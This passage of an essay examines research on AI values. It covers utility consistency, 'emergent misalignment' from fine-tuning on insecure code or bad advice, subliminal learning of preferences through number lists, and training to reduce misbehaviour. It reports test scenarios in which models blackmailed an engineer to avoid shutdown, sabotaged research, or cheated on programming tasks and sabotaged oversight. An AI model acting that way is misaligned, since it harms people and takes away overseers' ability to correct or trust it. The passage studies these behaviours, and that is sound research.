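Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1, a goldfish has 0, and each has a variance of ½. The model should then choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. If the utilities and variances also predict choices that the researchers didn't use to estimate them, the model's preferences are consistent with one another.

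The fit was better for more capable models. Their preferences were also less likely to be circular, as when a model prefers a parrot to a goldfish, a goldfish to a hamster and a hamster to a parrot. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of such triples, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

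More capable models also had more similar utilities, even when they came from different families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because they learn from much of the same text. That is plausible, but companies also fine-tune their models to be helpful in similar ways, and the comparison doesn't separate the two influences. But in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 queries that set one value against another, and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI still had different priorities.

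Street's eccentrics were consistent too, so consistency doesn't guarantee sensible values. Mazeika and colleagues compared goods by fitting the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N units of each, such as N lives saved in a particular country. According to these curves, OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted either result.

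In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o the question about lives again in two formats. It again ranked some countries' lives above others when it had to favour one country in each pair, but it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries when they added a neutral answer.

Neither format is clearly the better guide. A waiter who has to choose between two equally deserving customers might always serve the one on his left without thinking that people on the left matter more. But a company would teach a model to say "no preference", and a bigot can say it too. We would learn more by giving GPT-4o a job such as sorting requests for medical supplies, without mentioning the value of anybody's life. Even then, we would need some assumptions about which of its choices were mistakes, as we did with Mara.

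Khan and colleagues' other results are harder to explain away. They gave five leading models survey questions about values, changing only the order of the possible answers or the reply format (a number or words). These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking a model to explain its rating first sometimes greatly changed its preferences.

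Khan and colleagues don't refute the finding that larger models choose more consistently, because they didn't repeat the test with 500 outcomes. But if a model's answer changes when the options are listed in reverse, it is hard to call that answer a basic principle. Perhaps the models have firm preferences on some subjects and make up an answer on others, as people do in surveys. Both studies cover only models trained by early 2025, so we can't infer from them what values a model could have.

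### Bad advice and villains

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions and counted answers that showed malice towards people or encouraged crime or unethical conduct. When a user asked for ten ways to get money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models fine-tuned on good advice didn't become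 misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to be active on a certain kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the bad training and strengthened each one in turn. The feature with the strongest effect is usually active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it in ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered like a comic villain. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, those models gave far fewer malicious answers.

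Wang and colleagues therefore suggest the following explanation:

1. In pre-training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones.
2. A nasty character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice about cars.
3. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars therefore strengthens the nasty character, since this makes the required answers more likely.
4. That character also does other nasty things, so the model's answers get worse on every subject.

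Some later work supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models that anyone can download. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the texts most closely connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven. A model's internal activity in response to a question before the bad training helped predict how well it would answer that question afterwards, so part of the pattern existed before that training.

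Taking on a villain's character may not fully explain why the model misbehaves. According to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, some other features become less active after the bad training, and strengthening them makes the model behave better. But weakening many of these features does little to make an ordinary model misbehave. Perhaps a model misbehaves only when it both acquires a villain's habits and loses some of its habits as a helpful assistant.

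This is the best evidence we have that human writing gives models' values a pattern. Bad advice about brakes has no logical connection with robbing banks, but we associate them because we can imagine the sort of person who would recommend both. The model seems to have learnt the same association, rather than just an unexplained liking for faulty brakes. However, Wang and colleagues were looking for malice and crime, so their 44 questions wouldn't have revealed whether the training had also given a model a passion for odd numbers of pebbles.

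The values that a model absorbs from human writing also needn't be as benign as Heylighen expected.

The experiments also weaken Dung's assumption that the reward function determines a system's final goal. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, with a score as its only feedback. It learnt to give wrong answers, as Dung would expect, but it also became malicious on other subjects, which the score didn't reward. In its written reasoning, a version without the usual safety training sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

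Most of these results concern what present training tends to produce. They don't rule out a model that gives bad advice about cars but is otherwise decent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises replications in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, but also mentions work on fine-tuning methods that avoid the broad effect. More realistic training doesn't always produce the broad effect either. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learnt to cheat on real programming tasks was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but didn't become malicious in general. The misalignment that insecure code caused in GPT-4o was also easy to reverse, since 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of it.

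Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a fairly small model until 40 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while 99 per cent were still coherent. Ethical sensitivity may therefore be easier to separate from other abilities than Railton suggested. But coherence is a low standard, and the model was far below the level of intelligence that concerned Railton.

### A liking that passes through numbers

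Emergent misalignment involves a type of character that we recognise. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) seem to have produced a preference with nothing like that behind it. They called the effect *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed in their own experiments:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
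2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and throw away any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on these lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Training on lists of numbers sometimes makes the student model say "cat" much more often, even though nobody could find any reference to cats in the lists.

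Nief and colleagues tested how robust the effect is. They first used a fine-tuning method called LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how complicated it can be. The liking for cats passed on best at rank 8 and the liking for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and a liking for dolphins didn't pass on at all. When they adjusted all the original weights instead, the effect disappeared.

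It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Nief and colleagues tried telling a Qwen model that it was Qwen, that it was ChatGPT, or nothing at all. The table gives the percentage of its answers that mentioned wolves after training at rank 8 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

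| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |
| None | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |

In the middle row, the model mentions wolves almost every time when it has the ChatGPT prompt and almost never when it has the Qwen prompt. We would hesitate to say that a model loves wolves if it names them only under a particular company's prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of the method. They couldn't check whether this explains all of Cloud and colleagues' results, because some came from fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how the service works.

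Though fragile, the effect shows that a model can acquire a preference without being given a reason for it. The student came to favour wolves without anyone even mentioning them. If asked why, it could presumably say that wolves are loyal and beautiful, since it has read many books that describe them that way. But these reasons played no part in how it acquired the preference.

Many people like wolves, and the student had learnt about them in pre-training. Its preference is therefore brute only in its origin, and anybody can see its point. It would be more interesting to know whether lists of numbers could pass on a preference with no obvious point, such as Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud. The student also does nothing about wolves except mention them, so Anscombe might doubt that it wants anything, as she did with the man who asked for a pin.

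### Rules with and without reasons

Companies also try to choose their models' values. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its model Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave and what it should value (Fortune, 2026). Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of it. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles, but Anthropic now thinks that Claude needs to understand *why* the company wants it to behave in certain ways to use good judgement in unforeseen situations. Anthropic compares this to trusting senior professionals to rely on their experience rather than a checklist.

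Claude's constitution still includes some absolute prohibitions, which Anthropic calls hard constraints, but Anthropic tries to explain those too, because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with" the reasoning. Anthropic accepts that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". It relies heavily on a chain of command, which settles whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI keeps revising it, and its *Model Release Notes* list changes from August 2026, including a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

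These documents are good evidence of what the companies want, but not of what their models value. Anthropic warns that Claude may not live up to the constitution. The study with 300,000 queries also found thousands of cases in which the principles of a model specification contradicted one another or were open to different interpretations.

Anthropic has tested whether reasons help. In earlier experiments, its researchers had put models in fictional situations where the models could protect themselves or their goals by doing something unethical. In one, an AI system learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such behavior by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three situations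 involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 3% |
| A small set of examples of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the right behaviour in almost the same situation as the test. For the third row, the researchers generated the examples by giving Claude extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and then removed these instructions before training. Claude still refused to misbehave in these examples, but it was more likely to explain why misbehaving would be wrong.

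The result in the last row is even more impressive. Its training examples are much less like the test, since a person has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Yet they worked about as well as the largest set of refusals with reasoning, which contained about 28 times as much text. The model trained on the advice examples also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

A model may learn to recognise examples of an AI refusing to blackmail people without learning the point of refusing, much as Kovesi's pupils could recognise "taks" without knowing what the word was for. If the model also learns what is wrong with blackmail, it has a basis for judging other cases, such as whether to forge a signature.

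But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The instructions for the third row also encouraged Claude to be honest, follow the rules and leave final decisions to people, so the examples may have conveyed a better attitude as well as better arguments. For the last row, Claude checked each answer against the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent, even though the unrevised answers were still advice about ethical dilemmas. The quality of the advice may be what matters, and explaining reasons is only part of good advice. The researchers were also studying their own company's models, and they admit that other companies might get different results.

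The models in the experiments with bad advice learnt from examples without any principles or reasons, yet they generalised broadly. The 120 examples of secure code that restored GPT-4o's good behaviour didn't include moral reasoning either. So a model doesn't always need reasons to generalise. It may need to connect the examples with a character it already knows. Villains are easy to recognise from a few pieces of bad advice, and GPT-4o had been a helpful assistant before the insecure code corrupted it. But models were probably less familiar with the character of a conscientious AI that accepts being shut down, since there can't have been many stories about one before companies began to train them.

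Kutasov and colleagues similarly suspect that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI systems do in science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. So they tried training on pre-training-style documents about the constitution and new stories about admirable AI systems. Few if any of these stories concerned blackmail, yet in one experiment the training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories also described the characters' reasons for their actions, so again we can't tell how much the reasons contributed.

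It is also unclear how far Claude holds these values as its own. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on the constitution, a model could give different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Similarly, a person who has learnt his church's teachings but doubts them might give one answer when asked what the church teaches and another when asked what he believes.

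All this evidence comes from a few of Anthropic's models and concerns which methods work well at present. It doesn't rule out a model that holds to a bare rule as firmly as to an explained one. A more direct test would use a rule with no obvious point. We could fine-tune one model to always write lists with an odd number of items, and give another the same examples along with a reason, such as that its readers need a middle item. Then we could ask each to list the four seasons. If the first model added a fifth, it would be following its rule much as the man with the pebbles follows his. The second might list only four, since its reason didn't apply.
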